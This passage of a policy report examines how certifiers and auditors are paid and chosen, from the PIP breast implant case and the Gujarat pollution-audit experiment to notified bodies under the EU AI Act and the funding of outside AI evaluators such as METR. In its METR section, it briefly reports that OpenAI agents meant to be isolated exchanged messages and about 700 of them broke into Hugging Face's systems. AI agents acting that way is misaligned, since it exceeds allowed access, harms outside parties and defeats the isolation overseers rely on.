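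| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirmed the principle of liability and quashed all or part of the three 2021 judgments |

In the Aix case, the finding that TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary had failed in their duties is therefore final, but the damages are not. The Aix court had made the two companies pay for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the first audit that should have uncovered it took place in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent this and the other open questions to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that Lyon's judgments could be appealed, and in November 2023 the company still expected the French proceedings to continue.

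In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Monitoreamos' *Tribunal francés ordenó indemnización a favor de víctimas de prótesis mamarias* reported that the women's lawyer counted 35,000 victims in six cases. At the same average, their compensation would total about €580 million. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only 13 awards, made three months before the Cour de cassation reopened the question of damages.

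A certifier in 2004 could hardly have expected a bill of that size. Nearly twenty years later, the courts were still arguing about the amount, and those outside France had mostly set it at zero. If a certifier had expected such a bill, L in the inequality D + R > p × L would have been very large, and overlooking anything would have been very expensive. Euronews (2021) reported that one of TÜV Rheinland's lawyers told a French court that claimants had made the company a scapegoat because it was solvent. This is partly true, since certifiers face this kind of liability mainly when the maker cannot pay.

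### An invented hip

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* newspaper tested how notified bodies treat a new client. Their reporters invented a large metal-on-metal hip replacement, the Changi, based on a device that its maker had recalled on safety grounds in 2010. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations (Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, 2012). There were 78 such bodies at the time, according to a *BMJ* editorial that Schiwago (2012) reposted.

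According to Newcastle University's summary, *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval. One representative said they were on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. The body's fee also depended on whether the hip passed. This is a direct example of D, the extra income from a pass, and EU law already forbade notified bodies to tie remuneration to results. The trade was also international. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting in Seoul where reporters posing as a Chinese company discussed a licence for the European market.

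No body issued a final certificate, and the reporters did not choose the 14 at random, so the exercise does not show how common such leniency was. The Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* denied that Hungarian bodies had certified the hip, signed a contract or made an offer. The method still suited the problem, because a reporter posing as a client can hear things that a certifier's salesman would not put in writing.

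### What the Medical Device Regulation changed

The EU began to tighten its supervision in 2013 and then replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021. Under the new rules, the national authority now visits and examines a candidate with a joint assessment team appointed by the Commission, normally one Commission expert and two experts from other member states. Experts from countries whose patients might be hurt can therefore object to a lax designation, which weakens the incentive in the small-country example.

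By December 2025, 51 notified bodies had a designation under the regulation, according to the European Commission, down from 78 in 2012. The fall does not show how many of the old bodies were bad, because Brexit removed the British ones and others may have decided that the work was no longer worth the expense.

Several of the new inspection rules appear to respond to what went wrong at PIP. At least once every five years, the notified body must visit the manufacturer without warning and test a sample of the devices or of the production. It must keep its plan for these visits secret. For the highest-risk devices, its regular checks must also include, where appropriate, whether the quantities of material bought or made match the quantities in the finished products. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. This rotation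 addresses the attachment that Moore and colleagues observed in their experiments, but it does less to reduce financial pressure, because the new auditor's employer still wants to keep the client.

Annex VII of the regulation contains the independence rules. A notified body must be independent of the manufacturer, its competitors and anyone else with an interest in the device. It may not advise the manufacturer on designing, making or marketing the devices it assesses, or have links to a consultancy that does. Staff who used to work for a client may not assess that client for three years. Managers' and assessors' pay may not depend on the results, and managers' declarations of interest are public. Another article requires the body to publish a list of its standard fees. These rules remove D for the people who do the assessments, but no rule limits how much of a body's revenue may come from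 a single client.

The regulation also restricts shopping for a certifier. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must declare any application that another body refused or that it withdrew before a decision. These rules make it harder to secretly raise k, the number of attempts in the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k. The next certifier sees the declarations, but patients and surgeons do not. A manufacturer can still ask several bodies informally how they would view a product before it applies to one, much as the reporters did with the Changi hip.

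### Delay, scarcity and the proposed revision

The strongest complaint about the regulation is that it made certification slow. Devices already on the market needed new certificates under stricter rules, and few bodies had been designated when the regulation took effect. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadline. The extension moved the end of the transition to December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the risk class. The Commission justified it by the risk of shortages and of critical devices disappearing from the market, and blamed both unprepared manufacturers and the bodies' limited capacity. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes that legislators have extended the transition several times without solving the problem.

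Scarcity does make it easier for a notified body to be strict. A body with a year of work waiting loses little when a strict decision drives a client away, and the client has few places to go, so R is small. But a queue also keeps good devices from patients, and small manufacturers probably suffer most because they bring in the least revenue. Evidence that the new rules have kept dangerous devices off the market is much harder to find. Comparing the two regimes would be difficult anyway while devices with old certificates remain on sale, which they will until 2027 or 2028.

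On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Four days earlier it had published separate draft rules on how notified bodies should carry out assessments, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026). Osborne Clarke lists the main changes. Notified bodies would have to charge small companies less, could do some audits remotely and would inspect less often where the risk is low. Joint assessment teams would help monitor the bodies every year instead of every five years. Certificates, now valid for at most five years, would generally have no expiry date but would still be reviewed periodically, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*. The Commission could also charge fees for assessing and monitoring notified bodies, the European Parliament notes, which would give their supervisors income from outside national budgets.

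The proposal thus supervises notified bodies more closely but lets them be less strict in supervising manufacturers. Annual monitoring should help to discover a lax body sooner. Remote audits are more worrying because a manufacturer usually has to prepare for them, and PIP's employees hid the gel whenever they knew that someone was coming. The proposed "structured dialogue" between the body and the manufacturer throughout the assessment should reduce misunderstandings and delay, but it also gives the two sides more time to become friendly.

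### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses this system for some "high-risk" AI systems, but it lets providers assess others themselves, including those used for hiring, education or credit decisions. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need a notified body unless they have fully applied the official technical standards. When AI is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, the notified body for that product assesses the AI as part of its usual product assessment.

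Article 31 requires a notified body to have legal personality, sufficient expert staff, adequate cybersecurity and liability insurance. The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. It must also be able to judge the work of any outside experts it uses, which matters where few people have the necessary skills.

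On several points that the PIP case made important, the AI Act is looser than the rules for medical devices.

| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | National authority with a joint assessment team | National authority, with a right for the Commission and other states to object |
| Who chooses the body | The manufacturer | The provider, except for systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities |
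| Staff pay | May not depend on results | Article 31 has no rule on pay |
| Visits without warning | At least once every five years | No fixed duty |
| Rotation of lead auditors | Generally after three years | No rule |

Under the exception in the second row, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, so the provider cannot choose its assessor. Legislators evidently thought free choice too risky in these cases, but kept it for similar systems sold to private customers.

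In its periodic audits under the AI Act, a notified body may run additional tests but does not have to. TÜV Rheinland was in a similar position at PIP, where it could have tested implants and did not. An AI provider can also change its product with a software update, so an auditor who relies on the documentation has even more reason to check that it matches the system in use.

The Act gives notified bodies no role in assessing general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and most AI agents. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of these models and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the EU's scientific panel on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office will be able to reclaim its costs when it establishes a breach of the Act. The firm at fault then pays, but only after the finding and without having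 chosen the examiner. An agent that a company uses to sort job applicants can still be a high-risk system, even though the AI Office supervises the developer of its underlying model.

Notified bodies will have to wait for most of their AI work. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

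The lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. It also affects how much work notified bodies will have, because biometric providers cannot choose to assess themselves until there are standards to apply. Emergo by UL explains that under the Commission's revision of the device rules, AI in a medical device would need no additional certification under the AI Act. The obligations for general-purpose models were not delayed and have applied since August 2025.

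## Assigning and paying testers from a common pool: the Gujarat experiment

EU law regulates notified bodies in detail but still lets the manufacturer choose and pay them. Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their own pollution auditors until 2009, when four economists and the state's regulator took both powers away from a randomly chosen half of the plants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the two halves over two years. Because assignment was random, this comparison isolates the reform's effect better than comparisons between rating agencies or garages, which also differ in other ways.

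### Audits for less than the cost of measuring

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state had not stopped factories from dumping waste water into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded in 1996 by requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which oversaw about 20,000 plants.

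The scheme required each audit team to have four members with relevant degrees and to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed a false report could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

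The prices help explain why. Plants and auditors said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and the plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 on average. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, put the cost of a thorough audit at 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Textile plants, which made up most of the sample, were at the top of that range. Many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

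The board barely reviewed the reports because it did not trust them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored them, and lost. The prescribed penalties (L in the inequality D + R > p × L) were large, but nobody repeated the auditors' measurements, so the chance of discovery (p) was close to zero.

### Four changes at once

The researchers listed 633 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that probably needed an audit and randomly assigned half to the reform. They then applied the same eligibility check to both halves, which left 473 plants, 233 of them in the reformed group. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

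Plants in the reformed group had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. At the start of each year, any certified private audit firm could volunteer, and more did so than the researchers needed. Each participating firm received plants in proportion to its number of teams.

The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool, regardless of the audit's findings. This covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.

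Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, a procedure called a back-check. They measured the same pollutants at the same points without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the probability of a back-check but not which plants the colleges would visit. The colleges were qualified to audit only a larger class of plant, so they could not take these plants on as clients.

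In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

d = (a − b) / s

where a is the auditor's reading, b is the back-check reading and s is the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged d across the water pollutants and across the air pollutants, and took the mean of the two averages as the auditor's score. A score of zero meant no overall difference from the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The published formula has a weakness, since an auditor who reports one pollutant too high and another too low by the same amount can still score zero.

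In terms of the inequality, the fixed fee removed D, though a plant could still offer a bribe. Random assignment removed most of R, and back-checks raised p. If each of ten plants has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. An auditor who invented every reading would very probably face a check, although a single false report could easily go unchecked. Accuracy pay added to L, since an auditor who fell from the top band to the bottom lost 17,500 rupees per audit.

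Duflo and colleagues argue that these measures depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. An honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more in travel, sampling and analysis than an invented one, while the fee was only 21,000 rupees above the ordinary average. With back-checks alone, plants could still choose their auditors, who would then have a reason to seem lenient. If auditors had been assigned at the old price, the fee would not have covered the measurements.

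### False passes fell by four-fifths

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the ordinary group. The auditors there did not know that this could happen, and the results did not affect their pay or reach the regulator.

The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Ordinary auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within it, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Ordinary auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the back-checks found 19 per cent. This bunching resembles the excess of cannabis results just above 20 per cent THC, but in Gujarat the researchers had a second measurement to compare the auditors' reports with.

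In the ordinary group, 56 per cent of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limit. The auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher, and Duflo and colleagues treat this gap as the rate of false passes. The table shows how much of the gap remained under the reform.

| Excess of auditors' readings over back-checks, in percentage points | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
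| Within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Within the limit, water | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Within the limit, air | 31.1 | −3.4 |
| Just below the limit, all pollutants | 27.0 | 8.5 |

False passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The small negative figure for air means that auditors under the reformed system reported slightly more violations than the back-checkers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some false reporting continued, particularly on water.

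Plants knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance, so some may have run their filters during the visit and switched them off before the back-check, which would make an honest auditor look lenient. But plants in both groups knew the dates, so this cannot explain why the gap was so much smaller in one group.

About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. If the dirtiest plants were less likely to file in one group than in the other, the comparison would be biased. When the researchers reweighted the data to allow for differences between plants that did and did not file, the fall in false passes was 19 points instead of 23.

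### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Auditors had volunteered for the reform, so the honest ones might have been more eager to join. The experiment can test this because some firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at once, including 9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second.

Among all auditors, a reading from a plant under the reform was 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance than one from an ordinary plant. When Duflo and colleagues compared each audit firm only with itself, the difference was 18 points. The same firm reported more violations at plants that had not hired it, so better auditors joining the reform cannot explain the difference. The extra income cannot explain it either, because a firm could have spent it on careful work in both groups of plants.

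The evidence is weaker on a stricter measure, which subtracts the back-check from the auditor's reading of the same pollutant at the same plant. Ordinary auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations too low, and the reform reduced this gap by 0.21 standard deviations. Within the same firms the improvement was 0.15, and there would be a 12 per cent chance of a difference at least that large if the reform had no real effect. This estimate is imprecise because far fewer readings had a back-check.

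Accreditation, which screens out bad firms, would have missed most of the problem. An accrediting body that examined these firms' staff and methods would have found them competent, since they could measure pollution properly when they had a financial incentive to do so.

### Cleaner water from the worst polluters

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the ordinary one. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. Air pollution was only 0.05 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts came from plants polluting far above those limits.

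This fits the way the board punished violations. It warned plants of closure or cut off their utilities in more than 70 per cent of the cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of violations below 1.5 times the limit. Accurate testing changes behaviour only if someone acts on the results, so the worst polluters had far more to fear from an accurate report than the rest.

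*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28 per cent fall in emissions. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also high.

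A parallel experiment raised official inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a randomly chosen half of a larger group of plants. The board cited these plants more often, but in the preliminary results their pollution fell by only about 0.10 standard deviations, a drop that could be due to chance. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gujarat needed more reliable reports at least as much as it needed more inspections.

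### Accuracy pay and the cost of an audit

The researchers had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so the results can be attributed only to the reform as a whole. Accuracy pay began a year later than the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. In the first year, reported pollution in the reformed group fell from season to season, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group and to the earlier trend.

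This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the main result, because the estimate assumes that the researchers described the trend correctly and that nothing else changed at the same moment. They had also just shown auditors their first-year accuracy scores, which might have made some auditors more careful even without the money. In addition, the jump is in reported pollution, not in measured accuracy. The researchers had back-checks from both groups only at the end of the second year, so they could not compare accuracy before and after the change.

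Back-checks may also work by themselves. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at an ordinary plant, where they had not expected one, reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

An ordinary audit cost around $500. Doing the audits properly cost about $400 more per plant each year, and the back-checks added $180, roughly doubling the cost. Duflo and colleagues estimated the total costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits from lower pollution at $7,300. They valued the benefits using pollution charges in China and Colombia, and their cost estimate included only part of what plants spent on cleaning up. In the report to their funder, they said they could not rule out that the reform left society no better off.

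The experiment's cost figures are more useful for budgeting than its benefit estimates. Back-checking a fifth of the work accounted for less than a third of the extra spending, and much of the rest paid for measurements the auditors should already have been taking.

### Why the results might not last or transfer

The experiment lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers who keep meeting the same auditors might start to collude with them. However, auditors who knew the scheme would end soon had less reason to protect their place in it, so a permanent scheme might have a stronger effect.

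Research funders paid for the pool, so the experiment did not test whether a pool stays independent when the audited plants fund it. The plants would have no say over an individual auditor, but together they could press for low fees or few back-checks. Duflo and colleagues proposed charging the plants, which already paid the board smaller fees for sampling, and making non-payment an offence. Without a legal obligation, the dirtiest plants would have the strongest reason not to pay.

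The researchers also warn that some testers need time to learn a client's business. A financial auditor, for example, might do better with an assignment of several years, chosen by someone other than the client, than with a new client every year.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the result was obvious, calling the old system a bad, even disingenuous, baseline and noting that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small engineering works. The criticism is fair about the direction of the result, but the old system was a real, court-ordered scheme with certified teams and rotation. Gulzar05 also accepts that the study helped overcome resistance inside the regulator.

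### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. The audits existed under a court order, so the board also needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. State software has assigned auditors since March of that year, and neither the plants nor the board's officials can influence the choice.

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that funded the study, officials had not adopted back-checks by 2019 and were still checking the reports instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. The changes the board approved did not include accuracy pay, which the researchers had not recommended. J-PAL describes plants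 paying a fixed cost for their audits, but neither J-PAL nor 3ie mentions a common pool among the board's changes.

Gujarat thus kept the measures that reduce D and R but dropped the one that raises p. Auditors there no longer have to please a plant to be hired again, but the plant can still offer them money for a clean report, and nobody repeats their readings to check them. By the researchers' reasoning, assignment without back-checks should work less well than the package they tested. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures for the accuracy of audits since 2015, so the permanent scheme may be much better than the old one or only slightly better.

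The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on their own versions of the scheme but made no changes. Neither state had existing auditors or a court order to build on, and their plants continued to certify themselves. The planning body NITI Aayog endorsed the Gujarat rules in 2018, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the study in its guidance on independent verification.

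India's national government went further in August 2025 with the Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), which assign registered auditors to projects at random. Auditors may not audit their own work or projects in which they have a financial interest, and the government can bar them for falsifying data. In June 2026, the environment minister said that audits were now mandatory for companies with environmental permits (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026).

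The national rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not require anyone to independently repeat an auditor's measurements, although government inspections continue and an official's report prevails over an auditor's. The rules also list audits assigned by a project's own developer among an auditor's duties, which seems to let some companies choose their auditors. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* called for pooled payment, rotation and strong penalties, and reported that nearly one in five posts at the central pollution board was vacant in May 2025. A regulator that short of staff will struggle to check audit reports and to act on honest ones.

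### The four changes in a test of AI agents

In a test of AI agents, a body that no developer controls would draw the test team for each pair of agents at random from an approved list, much as the rejected American plan would have assigned rating agencies. Developers would pay into a pool, such as the proposed AI assessment fund, and the pool would pay the team a fixed fee whether or not the agents worked safely together. The fee would have to cover enough tokens for every run, or teams would skimp on runs as Gujarat's auditors skimped on samples. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests without notice, so developers would have to keep the tested versions available until these back-checks ended. Teams whose results were closest to the repeats would earn more, which would give them a reason to work carefully. Lucas thought assigned rating agencies would lack such a reason.

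Repeating a test is harder with agents than with a chimney, because the same agents can behave differently from one run to the next. If a pair of agents fails 30 per cent of the time, a team should expect about six failures in 20 runs, with a standard deviation of about two, so one honest team could easily report four and another eight. Accuracy pay based on 20 runs would therefore depend mostly on luck. With 200 runs, the standard deviation of the failure rate drops from about 10 percentage points to about 3.

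Deciding which agent caused a failure is a more serious difficulty, because no instrument can settle a disagreement between two careful teams. If pay depended on agreement, each team would have a reason to give the verdict it expected from the other, even when it thought that verdict was wrong. Repeating the same scenarios would also confirm the results even if the scenarios were badly chosen. It would be safer to limit accuracy pay to outcomes that a program can check, such as whether an agent cancelled another user's job, and to pay people a fixed fee to review disputed verdicts.

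## How outside evaluators of AI models are paid, and what the new laws allow

Developers of AI models already use outside testers, mostly on terms the developers set. The results usually reach the public in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes its abilities, risks and testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for leading models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

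Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations on their own models. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from the developers they help to evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. In the mapping, funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce in so small a field.

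The mapping covers only what developers chose to cite. It misses any outside test that a developer commissioned but left out of the card, so it cannot reveal lab shopping. It also misses funders that neither side disclosed, so the true network is probably denser. The count gives a quick test the same weight as a study that took months. Most importantly, the mapping shows who pays, but not whether evaluators funded by developers report milder results. AI has no equivalent yet of the comparison between Moody's and S&P before and after 1974.

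### What a developer can take away

In the inequality D + R > p × L, R is the future business a tester loses by being strict. For an evaluator of AI models, R includes several things besides fees.

Developers can also support evaluators with free computing and early access to models. Tests of agents use so many tokens that a free allowance can be worth as much as a large grant. Early access matters because only an evaluator that sees a model before release can influence the decision to release it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have not been able to examine developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards work. An evaluator that does get this access has more to lose if the developer does not invite it back.

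Developers may also control what the evaluator publishes, hold shares in it, or offer its staff jobs. Job offers are especially awkward because they benefit individual employees and will not appear in the evaluator's accounts.

Developers do not always want a reassuring verdict, because a finding that a model is alarmingly capable can work as advertising. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have allowed and promoted somewhat frightening results to their own advantage by deciding who gets access and what to feature in system cards. An evaluator that depends on developers for publicity could therefore lean towards overstating capabilities as well as understating risks.

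Technical measures can limit some kinds of developer influence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on one pilot: "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that cannot see the prompts cannot train its model on them or lobby against them, but it can still decide which evaluators to admit to the next pilot.

### METR without company money

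The evaluator METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It still depends on AI companies to some extent, because it uses what it calls "significant free tokens". Its donors include Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office.

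METR's rule on donations from lab employees was once looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the money stayed below half of METR's funding. She gave this and METR's free access to models as examples of its conflicting incentives.

AVERI, an institute that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage set up to promote audits of AI developers, accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of these companies. Brundage said he welcomed their donations because the employees "know where the bodies are buried". Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to pay for 14 staff over two years, or about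 $464,000 per person per year. Two of its funders have a stake in how the law develops. Fathom, a non-profit, drafted model legislation for independent verification organisations, and the AI Underwriting Company works on insurance for AI.

The largest known test of METR's policy came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR investigated on site at OpenAI for six days, without payment, and published its findings on 26 August, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

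The inquiry used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. At AVERI's planned costs, that would pay for one employee for about ten months. An evaluator funded by donations would have struggled to spend that much on six days' work, so the inquiry's thoroughness depended on OpenAI's credits. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's analysis ran on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Such a model could share the blind spots of the agents whose records it reads.

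The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, which suggests that the credits did not secure a favorable report. The short visit may have mattered more. The activities leading up to the breach began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. METR would have found it hard to examine two months of events in depth in six days, however honest it was about what it saw.

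An attacker stole one of METR's access keys and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of free credits that an unnamed developer had supplied (Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*). That is 50% more than the whole OpenAI inquiry used.

METR's work with Anthropic is evidence that it can criticise a developer and keep its access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, relying partly on material Anthropic had not made public. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and faulted a survey of Anthropic's model use for its sample size, questions and framing. Six months later METR published another study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which suggests that the criticism did not end their dealings. This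 is only one case, and less famous evaluators cannot count on the same treatment, because excluding them would do less harm to a developer's reputation.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Developers have also paid for some public benchmarks, which look more neutral because anyone can read the scores. Epoch AI, a research institute, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Epoch made this public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test. Epoch said its contract had prevented an earlier announcement, and conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose the funding to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch kept back a separate set to check for cheating. In the first weeks after the announcement, outsiders comparing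 OpenAI's score with a rival's could not have known that only OpenAI had access to the questions.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. It began as a university project and became a company in 2025. It has raised venture capital and sells evaluations to model developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that some developers could privately test several versions of a model on Arena and withdraw the scores they disliked, and that Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

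Publishing only the best of 27 privately tested variants is ratings shopping with a single tester. If the variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would score about two standard deviations above their average. Arena's operators replied that it is not unfair for one developer to submit more models than another. That is reasonable if the public sees every score, but a developer that can hide 26 results gains an advantage that grows with its budget. The same would apply if an organization hosting agent tests let firms run private trials.

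### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define independence for this field. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The company whose system is being evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares, and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for that company or its direct competitors. METR reports against AEF-1, and its staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

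On 28 November 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a broad attack on the forum's claim to independence. It traces links between the forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks whether the public would trust an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" if its money came from people invested in oil companies.

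People involved in the forum answered by pointing him to AEF-1. Five days later, Bak-Coleman (2026) listed its loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

The checklist's clearest gap concerns employment. It asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer, so it misses people who have just left, have recently finished consulting work or are considering an offer. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks, but the standard did not require the checklist to mention them. Bak-Coleman also found that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention the earlier job. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

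AEF-1 also bars control only by the firm under evaluation. Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI, and the evaluator would only have to disclose Anthropic's shareholding. In a similar real case, Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of the assessors it would admit to its offices. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's money would push an evaluator towards harshness, much as an investor betting on a fall in price wants a low credit rating. Two American heart associations handle the equivalent problem in medicine by letting experts with ties to a rival manufacturer discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

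His remaining criticisms are harder to address by amending a form. AEF-1 can do little about an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The loopholes on employment and competitors are real and would be easy to close with a look-back period, a question about pending job offers and a ban on control by competitors. The broader argument is weaker as evidence of bias, because links on a chart do not show that any evaluator changed a result, and METR's criticisms of Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence against it. Bak-Coleman also makes a separate argument, that legitimacy depends on how a reasonable outsider would see the arrangement. METR's conflict policy applies a similar test. By that standard, an evaluator has to worry about its donors' investments even if the donors never try to influence its work. Excluding everyone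 who has worked in the industry would rule out many of the people who know how these systems work, though, because the developers employ them.

### What the laws say about pay

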